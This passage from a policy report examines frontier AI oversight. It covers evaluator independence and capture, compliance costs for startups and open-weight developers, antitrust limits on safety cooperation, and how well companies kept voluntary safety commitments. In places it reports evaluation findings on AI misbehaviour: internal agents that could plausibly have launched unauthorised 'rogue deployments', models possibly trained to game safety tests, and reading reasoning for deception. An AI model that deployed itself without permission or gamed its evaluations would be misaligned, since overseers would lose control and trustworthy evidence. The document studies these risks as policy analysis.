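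On the White House task force, Kupor came from a firm that has invested in OpenAI and campaigned against state AI laws. Kratsios came from Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. Meta has since bought a 49% stake in Scale AI. The other vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a lawyer from the Federal Trade Commission. The chair, Jay Clayton, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has supervised FINRA. These different backgrounds can lead people to favor different rules. An investor in startups may want lighter rules for everyone, while a former OpenAI researcher may want strict rules that OpenAI already meets.

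Defenders of such moves usually argue that hardly anyone else knows how to test a frontier model. The British institute hired its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and it still reported weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. The Trump administration went to the other extreme and rejected a CAISI director for having worked at Anthropic, but it hasn't applied that standard to people from investment firms.

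Federal ethics rules limit moves between government and industry but don't ban them. New officials generally have to avoid matters involving a former employer for a year. Former officials can't lobby the government about a specific matter they handled, and senior ones can't lobby their old agency for a year, but they can take a job at a frontier developer the day after they leave. None of these rules covers private evaluators such as METR or a private body such as SAFA.

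### Money

Congress funds CAISI, so developers can't cut its budget if they dislike a result. But if that budget is too small to pay for enough engineers or computing power, the agency needs the companies' help to run its tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to ABC News. That request conflicts with the simplest theory of capture, in which companies want a weak regulator, though OpenAI's plan would give CAISI no power to block a model.

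METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens (credits for running their models). It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This support creates a much weaker conflict of interest than a fee would, but METR couldn't easily replace the access if a company took it away.

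Auditors under the White House Accord will have a more ordinary conflict, since each of the six companies must hire its own auditor by December 31. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff for this work. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it may well meet the criterion, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

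The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. The centers' government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities. Developers would dislike the time the added step would take, but the proposal is still one of the more practical ones because the government wouldn't need to create a new institution.

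### Agenda

When CAISI signed its agreement with Microsoft, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said the work would "advance the science of AI testing and evaluation", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. CAISI and Microsoft would test models and assess safeguards together. The methods they develop could later become the standard for companies that had no part in designing them.

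Testers may get used to reading a model's written reasoning to look for signs of deception. METR had access to such reasoning in its assessment of four companies in early 2026. A standard based on this practice would suit today's leading models, but it could unintentionally exclude a later entrant whose model failed the test because it didn't reason in readable text, even if it was just as safe.

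Methods can also spread between organizations. METR has worked with five large developers, belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency, is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR's methods overlook something, several regulators could overlook it too.

The interview study by Wei and colleagues gives some reason to take this channel seriously. They asked 17 AI policy experts which outcomes would count as capture in American AI policy, which companies were influencing that policy, and how. The table shows in how many interviews each channel of influence came up.

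| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Influence through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The study came out in 2024, before most of CAISI's agreements and all of the 2026 proposals. Its counts reflect the worries of a small group of experts and don't show how often companies changed a decision. Later research has mostly examined other parts of the policy process. Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied the arguments that accompany industry influence, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* covers public comments, which people without a testing agreement can also use to give regulators evidence.

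A more direct test would be to compare how an agency treats its partners with how it treats other developers. CAISI's record allows a rough comparison. In the autumn of 2025 it published a harsh evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement with it, whereas OpenAI, a partner, was the one that told the public about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. One innocent explanation is that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI had no confidences to keep. The government also had political reasons to criticize a Chinese company. But if confidentiality protects only partners, the public will get a distorted comparison of developers even when every test is fair.

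The best reply to the worry about agenda-setting is that there isn't much of a standard to entrench yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies may be training their models to do well on the existing tests. She wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that other researchers can argue about it. A government that wrote its tests alone wouldn't necessarily do better. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that no outside expert could catch a mistake.

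The White House may have more influence over CAISI's agenda than the companies do. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. (The administration has renamed the center CAISSI, to include "super intelligence".) A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

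### Why testers accept the terms

An evaluator that refused to cooperate with developers would see only released models, usually without access to their internal reasoning or a version with weaker safeguards. METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Such evaluations work when a developer publishes the model's parameters, but evaluators can't learn from them what OpenAI or Anthropic does with a model before selling it.

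Cooperation hasn't always spared the companies criticism. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other things, it objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR more access that autumn.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have made these hard to shut down. None of the four companies could veto the report.

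The same report is also the best evidence of the drawbacks of cooperation. Any company could have left the project without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether another developer joined and dropped out. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. Good editors also cut such claims, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected its judgment.

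METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, and a fully captured evaluator would probably not have published the findings it did. But those findings all concern companies that agreed to give METR access, and a regulator also has to deal with companies that refuse.

### Which safeguards exist

Most of the proposed safeguards exist only in part, and several of them depend on a company's continued goodwill.

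| Safeguard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to models | No federal law requires it. CAISI and METR both rely on voluntary agreements. |
| Right to publish findings | METR has it at Anthropic, subject to redactions. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR can disclose them at Anthropic. In its spring report it flagged only those it considered highly relevant. |
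| Recusal and cooling-off periods | Federal ethics rules cover government staff but not private evaluators. |
| Funding from outside the industry | Congress funds CAISI. Companies will pay the auditors that they hire under the accord. |
| Separation of standard-setters from assessors | The June order gives the National Security Agency's director a part in both. |

Anthropic has gone furthest in offering access voluntarily. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that from October six METR staff had company computers, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic couldn't veto the publication of their risk analysis. The redactions in November show that the lack of a veto isn't enough, because a company that can't block a conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence for it.

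Guaranteed access would probably help more than any of the other safeguards. FINRA's examiners can demand records from a brokerage, and a firm that refuses risks a ban, so the examiners don't need the firm's goodwill to do their work. An AI evaluator with the same right could contest more redactions and include more unflattering claims without worrying about whether it would be invited back. Someone would still have to decide which secrets are too dangerous to publish, but it would be better to leave that decision to an official with a security clearance than to the company under review.

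## What would the rules cost smaller, open-weight and foreign rivals?

Most small AI companies would pay nothing under the current proposals, because the rules would cover only developers with very large models, very large revenues or both. Startups just above a threshold and businesses that build on open-weight or Chinese models have the most to lose. The number of these companies depends mostly on where lawmakers or a standards body set the thresholds.

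### A worked example

As an illustration, if a rule made every covered developer employ ten evaluation engineers at $1 million each, the salary Thomas uses as a benchmark, the team would cost each developer $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The team would cost it about 0.015% of that annual revenue. A hypothetical startup with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 20% on the same team.

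That makes the rule look ruinous for startups. But a startup with $50 million in revenue can't pay for a frontier model out of what it earns, so its investors must be paying for most of it. They would compare the cost of the team with the cost of training:

1. A training run at Thomas's threshold takes 10^26 operations.
2. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
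3. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

The team would therefore add about 7% to the cost of one run, which probably wouldn't stop an investor already willing to spend $140 million on computing. At a threshold of 10^25 operations, the run would cost only $14 million, and the team would add about 70% to that. Anthropic's framework uses this lower threshold, but it also has a financial condition that would exempt this startup.

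A benchmark threshold, which Hassabis prefers, can also cover a capable model that was cheap to train. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a developer could replicate a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 for single-digit millions in 2026. If a startup spent $5 million training a model that reached the benchmark, the evaluation team would cost twice as much.

| | Leading lab | Startup with a large model | Startup with a cheap, capable model |
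|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $68 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of one training run | $140 million or more | $140 million | $5 million |
| Team's cost as a share of revenue | 0.015% | 20% | 20% |
| Team's cost as a share of one run | 7% or less | 7% | 200% |
| Covered at 10^26 operations? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covered at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue? | Yes | No | No |
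| Covered by a benchmark? | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A benchmark threshold is the worst option for a startup with a cheap model, but it makes the most sense for safety, because a model that can hack into a bank is dangerous even if it cost only $5 million to train.

Changing who pays would be better than exempting the model. In Thomas's plan, the SRO's own staff would do the testing and auditing, funded by a levy on computing power. A startup that bought little computing power would pay little, even if its model needed as many tests as Anthropic's. It would still have to answer the examiners' questions and fix whatever they found, but it might not need ten engineers to do it.

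### Thresholds already in law

California and New York both use a test that would exempt the two startups in the example from the main duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), both laws define a frontier model by the same computing threshold and a "large" developer by annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally planned to define large developers by computing alone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act adopted California's revenue test instead. That change helps startups that raise a lot of money for one very large training run before they have many customers.

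Both laws add the computing used to fine-tune a model, or train it further, to the computing used for its original training. A small company could therefore fine-tune somebody else's model and end up with one above the computing threshold, but the revenue test would still keep the company out of the "large" category.

The European Union's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10^25 operations used in training, with no minimum revenue. The safety chapter in the EU's code of practice was written for only a few companies: its drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. That number may grow, because training gets cheaper every year and the threshold stays the same unless the European Commission changes it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that some models near or above the threshold are much smaller than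 the best-known ones, and that rising compliance costs are making their developers less competitive.

### What published estimates say about the cost

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, made one of the few cost estimates that compare models of different sizes. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed five extra employees would spend at least three months on internal tests, and added the costs of an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

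| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model in the table costs about 33 times as much as the smallest, but its compliance costs are less than twice as high. Compliance is therefore relatively harder on small developers, as critics say. But even for the smallest model, compliance would cost less than 1.5% of what the model costs, and The Future Society concluded that the EU could safely adopt stricter rules.

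The investment figures are much higher than those in the worked example because they include buying the chips, while the example is based on hourly rental. If a startup had to invest about $2 billion to train at 10^26 operations, the $10 million team would add only 0.5%. The estimate is three years old and covers a draft, so it is better evidence of how costs vary with size than of what a developer pays now.

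The Future Society allowed about €100,000 to €410,000 per model for an outside evaluation, but thorough audits could cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors need expertise in subjects as different as biological weapons and computer security, and predicts that many will have to subcontract some of the work. Prices may therefore rise if many developers need audits at once.

Estimates for state laws are weaker. Will Rinehart, a critic of AI regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). At $500 an hour, roughly the rate for an engineer who costs $1 million a year, the first year would cost between $0.5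 million and $1.4 million. These figures rest on language models' guesses, and the bill they read required regular outside audits, which California's SB 53 doesn't. But even the highest estimate is far below $10 million.

Official estimates aren't very reliable either. The Commerce Department once proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups replied that the figure was much too low. It also cites a federal audit of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

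Based on these numbers, reports and a basic outside evaluation would probably cost a developer with one new model a year about $1 million, and a large permanent testing team would cost several times more. A company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run can afford either, but one with a cheap model and little revenue might be able to afford only the reports and evaluation.

### What a 30-day wait would cost

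A delay could easily cost more than the tests. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, the policy writer Dean Ball writes that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of it.

A leading lab can keep selling its older models during a 30-day wait. When the Commerce Department's order forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic told customers that its other models would keep working. A startup with one product has nothing else to sell. If it spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, the wait costs it another $10 million, as much as the evaluation team costs in a year.

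But a 30-day review wouldn't necessarily add 30 days, since developers already give outsiders some time before a release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with the help of Claude and checked only some of them. Most of the recent testing periods lasted between a few days and four weeks:

- **GPT-5:** METR got access four weeks before release and spent three weeks on its evaluation.
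- **Claude Opus 4.5:** British government testers had eight days.
- **Claude Opus 4.6:** British testers had three working days, and CAISI had a week. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much longer.

A 30-day review would have added almost nothing to GPT-5's schedule and perhaps three weeks to Claude Opus 4.6's. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations, so 30 days isn't an unusual request. Apollo's decision also suggests that the shorter periods don't leave enough time for serious work.

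The wait could even help smaller competitors if it applied only to the leaders. Erickson estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If every leading model came out a month later and open models came out on time, the gap would shrink to three months. Once the open models crossed the threshold and had to wait too, the gap would return to four. A startup should therefore worry most about a review with no deadline, because it can plan for a 30-day wait but not for one that might last until its money runs out.

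### Who answers for a model that anyone can modify?

A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its customers, update its safeguards and switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this once people have downloaded the parameters. If somebody removes the safeguards and uses the model for a cyberattack, a regulator could blame the original developer, the person who modified the model or the company that hosted it.

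Making the developer responsible for every later version of its model would be the simplest rule, but it could lead developers to stop publishing advanced models. Meta can test its own model before release, but not every version that strangers might make from it. Making only the modifier responsible would be fairer to Meta, but it wouldn't help much when the modifier is an anonymous criminal.

The EU divides the responsibility. A company that modifies a model may become its legal provider if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to the infrastructure company Lyceum. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much computing would cost about $46 million at the prices in the worked example. Startups that adapt an open model to legal work or customer service would spend far less. But removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap, so the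 test is better at protecting startups than at identifying dangerous changes.

Original developers get less protection. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. This may soon affect Meta, which claimed in October that its new Muse Wonder model matched ChatGPT and Claude. Meta hadn't announced whether it would release the model's parameters, which affects how it must file in Europe (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

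Thomas would put the responsibility on American companies that deploy open-weight models. The SRO's government supervisor would keep a registry of models that had passed its publicly funded tests. Companies could deploy only registered models and would have to attest, under penalty, that they hadn't fine-tuned a model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

This would cost a startup almost nothing if it used a registered model unchanged. But a startup that fine-tunes the model would have to test its own version before it could honestly sign the attestation, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. It would also have no vote on the tests, since Thomas would leave companies that only deploy open-weight models out of the SRO. The supervisor could help by publishing a cheap standard test for modified models.

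The rules in force during 2026 were much lighter. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review. Meta and many open-source developers would probably also escape SAFA's first evaluations. That saves them money for now, but 李 reports that some people worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would struggle to help write its standards. If SAFA later extended its standards to open models, those developers would have to follow rules that competitors with closed models had written without them.

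### Foreign models and the case of Kimi K3

Foreign developers couldn't join Thomas's SRO. He argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or help test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and that foreign nationals couldn't get the necessary security clearances. Their models would still have to meet the SRO's standards in the American market. He would enforce this by regulating the American companies that offer the models, since an American regulator has little power over a developer in Beijing.

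Kimi K3, Moonshot's cheap Chinese model, is a good test of this plan. Thomas's rules would affect its users differently:

- **A business that buys access from an American cloud company or reseller** would have to wait until the SRO had certified the version on offer.
- **A business that runs K3 on its own computers** would need the model to be on the supervisor's registry. This assumes that it can download K3's parameters, as it could with earlier Kimi models.
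- **An individual who downloads K3 or reaches it through a foreign website** could probably ignore the rules without anybody noticing.
- **A customer outside the United States** could use K3 immediately.

Thomas accepts that blocking wouldn't stop a determined individual. He thinks the rules would still reach most of the volume and much of the risk, because businesses account for both. That seems right for accidents and careless use, but less convincing for deliberate attacks, since a criminal gang wouldn't buy K3 from a certified reseller.

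The economic effect could be large even if the safety benefit were small. American startups use cheap models to keep costs down, and competition from those models limits how much OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. If certification took three months, K3 could fall well behind newer models before an American cloud company could sell it, while a startup in Paris would have had it since the day of its release.

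The people certifying K3 would also work for a body that Moonshot's competitors belong to. Thomas partly avoids this problem by giving the registry of open-weight models to the government supervisor, but the SRO would still certify closed foreign models. Letting the supervisor hear a foreign developer's complaint directly would be safer. In the long run, Thomas favors the reciprocity between countries that Google proposes. That could work well between the United States and Britain, but Washington seems very unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for K3 any time soon.

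### When competitors may agree on safety

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so antitrust law limits what they can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

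Sharing a test for biological risk would probably survive that comparison, since it helps each company make a better product and doesn't stop any of them from selling one. A joint slowdown is much riskier, because competitors who agree to delay their models are agreeing to restrict output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act forbids. A company can still slow down alone, and Anthropic's 14-day wait raises no such problem because it didn't need a competitor's consent.

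Arguing that racing is dangerous may not protect the companies under antitrust law, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, claiming that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, but their main reason for a slowdown is also that competition makes them cut corners.

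### Allied Tube and the steel conduit vote

Agreements on standards can hurt competitors too. The leading precedent, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), is about conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings. Conduit was traditionally steel, and Indian Head made a plastic version. It asked the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. Many state and local governments adopted that code as law, and insurers and electrical inspectors relied on it.

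An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting in 1980. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies to plan how to defeat it. They recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no, and paid their expenses. The proposal to allow plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390.

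Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The steel companies hadn't broken any of the association's rules. They argued that their actions amounted to lobbying governments, since so many adopted the code, and American law generally protects joint lobbying even when its purpose is to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the companies had used their votes in a private body to set a standard that affected the market directly.

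SAFA could face a similar lawsuit. If its members adopted a standard requiring safeguards that no user can remove, no open-weight model could pass. If cloud companies and insurers then refused to deal with models that failed, Meta could argue that its closed competitors had voted its product out of the market, much as the steel companies did with plastic. Google's position would be particularly awkward because it helps to run SAFA, competes with Meta and owns one of the largest cloud businesses.

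SAFA would have a good defense if the standard were based on evidence of danger. *Allied Tube* doesn't bar competitors from writing standards together, and the Court recognized that private standards can benefit consumers when experts decide on the merits and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result. SAFA could protect itself by letting independent experts make the final decision, publishing their reasons and giving open-weight developers a vote. It could also send a proposed standard to CAISI and ask the government to adopt it, which would look more like ordinary lobbying. But the three companies could still be liable for any effect the standard had on the market independent of government adoption.

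### The exemptions that supporters want

Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer guidance on how labs may cooperate, and Amodei asked in September for the government's help with a joint slowdown. Felstead suggests several ways to provide it:

- **Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** This law already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and limits damages to the actual loss rather than three times that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger.
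- **Copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.** It lets competitors share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Congress could do the same for dangerous behavior in AI models.
- **Restore official guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their advice on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They could publish a new version that covers AI safety without waiting for Congress.
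- **Review individual agreements.** Companies can already ask the Justice Department what it thinks of a particular plan before they carry it out.

Thomas proposes that the law creating the SRO include an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until that law passes, the agreement he suggests under the Defense Production Act could protect the participants.

Supporters of an exemption can argue that legal uncertainty may already have limited useful cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may be the reason, though both companies also had trade secrets to protect. Cooperation could also help smaller companies. In his longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead suggests that labs could share computing power for safety tests, which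 would most help developers with little of their own.

Opponents such as Sacks worry that an exemption would protect a cartel. A joint slowdown could let the leading labs spend less on new models while still charging for old ones. Customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more. The companies would also learn a lot about each other's schedules, which could make it easier to coordinate on matters unrelated to safety.

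The two sides are mostly talking about different agreements, and each has a point. Sharing test methods and reports of dangerous incidents is useful and does little to restrict competition, so Congress could exempt it without much risk. An agreement to pause deserves more suspicion. Felstead would require it to be temporary, transparent and open to review, and a government agency should probably have to approve each one. Neither exemption needs to cover standards that exclude a competitor's product, so a company in Indian Head's position should still be able to sue.

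### Evidence of harm so far

The best data on how regulation affects releases come from Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly to data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them.

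Those results support the critics' claim that regulation can keep models off a market. But Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU. GovAI's data don't include any startups, so they can't show whether smaller developers were affected more. They also end before August 2026, when the EU could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. TechRepublic quotes a commentator who says startups struggle most with the Act because they have no in-house lawyers to handle the documentation, which is plausible but only one person's impression.

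In the United States, the clearest example of unequal treatment so far is access to the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House finished the framework by August 1 and showed it to a selected group of technology companies, but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the administration to publish it. A large lab that has read the framework can prepare its next model for the review, while a startup has to guess what the review requires. The exemption for American open-weight models reduces the harm, but developers can't easily rely on it if they aren't allowed to read its terms.

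The most expensive government action of the year affected a leading developer. Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models for more than two weeks, and its prospectus warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its customer relationships, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus has to list almost every risk, so the warning doesn't show how much Anthropic lost.

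Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what SB 53 has cost any developer, or documented a startup that gave up on a frontier model because of it. The law's revenue test makes such a case unlikely. The larger harms that critics describe, such as a certification process that startups can't afford or a SAFA standard that shuts out open models, are predictions about rules that nobody has written yet.

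## Has self-regulation kept its promises, in AI and in older industries?

As far as outsiders can tell, AI companies have kept a little over half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The largest developers have since loosened the promise that could have cost them the most. In older industries, self-regulation probably helped make American nuclear plants safer, but it didn't reduce chemical pollution, and it failed badly at the credit-rating agencies.

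### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included having outsiders try to break their models, guarding model weights (the trained parameters) against theft, and reporting what their models could and couldn't do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. The team searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if they found evidence. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

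The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, and Apple did worst with four, or 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores match the lower figure.) This weakness is worrying because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

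A zero means that a company hadn't shown publicly that it kept the promise, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. But the White House set up no way to check on the companies, so nobody else could supply the missing evidence. The study also can't show that the promises changed what the companies did. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway because it helps sell the product.

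Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. This could mean that an industry body helps its members keep their commitments, but the Forum's members are also the biggest developers, and the commitments suited them better than they suited companies that hardly train models. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with what is now CAISI. Google and Microsoft have since signed agreements too, so some scores would be higher today.

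### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen developers signed a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the number of signatories later grew to 20. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds.

The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories still hadn't published a framework in November.

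The companies' published safety frameworks don't commit them to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a pause, which doesn't require it to do anything.

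Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, triple the median, by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion. The companies could therefore have scored much higher using practices that already existed in their field, even though twelve-month-old policies in a new field will naturally look thin beside those of the nuclear industry.

According to the outside reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

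The institute campaigns for strict AI regulation and chose reviewers who share many of its worries, so the grades may be harsh. Mistral also complained that the index penalizes open-weight models. But readers can check whether a company has removed a promise from its policy. Four leading developers have loosened the same promise, which fits Thomas's account of the race between labs.

The companies have also shown some restraint since then. In September, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But that pledge and OpenAI's pause in training both came after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the Seoul commitments were supposed to make companies stop before any harm occurred.

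California's SB 53 now gives some of these documents legal force, because the state can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since they are less likely to violate a framework that commits them to less.

### Chemical plants and Responsible Care

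None of these studies compares companies that made promises with similar companies that didn't. That comparison is possible in the chemical industry, because American plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987 whether or not they belong to an industry program.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to follow codes on pollution, accidents and transport. The association wrote the codes, the companies reported on their own progress, and no government agency supervised the program.

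In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business. Members of the program improved more slowly than nonmembers. They concluded that the program had attracted companies that wanted the reputation of membership without doing the work, and that it had no explicit penalties to deter them.

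Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found an even worse result, estimating that the program raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. But they also found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the people living nearby bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If AI is similar, self-regulation should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as a model that damages a customer's files, and worst against risks that fall mostly on strangers.

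### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

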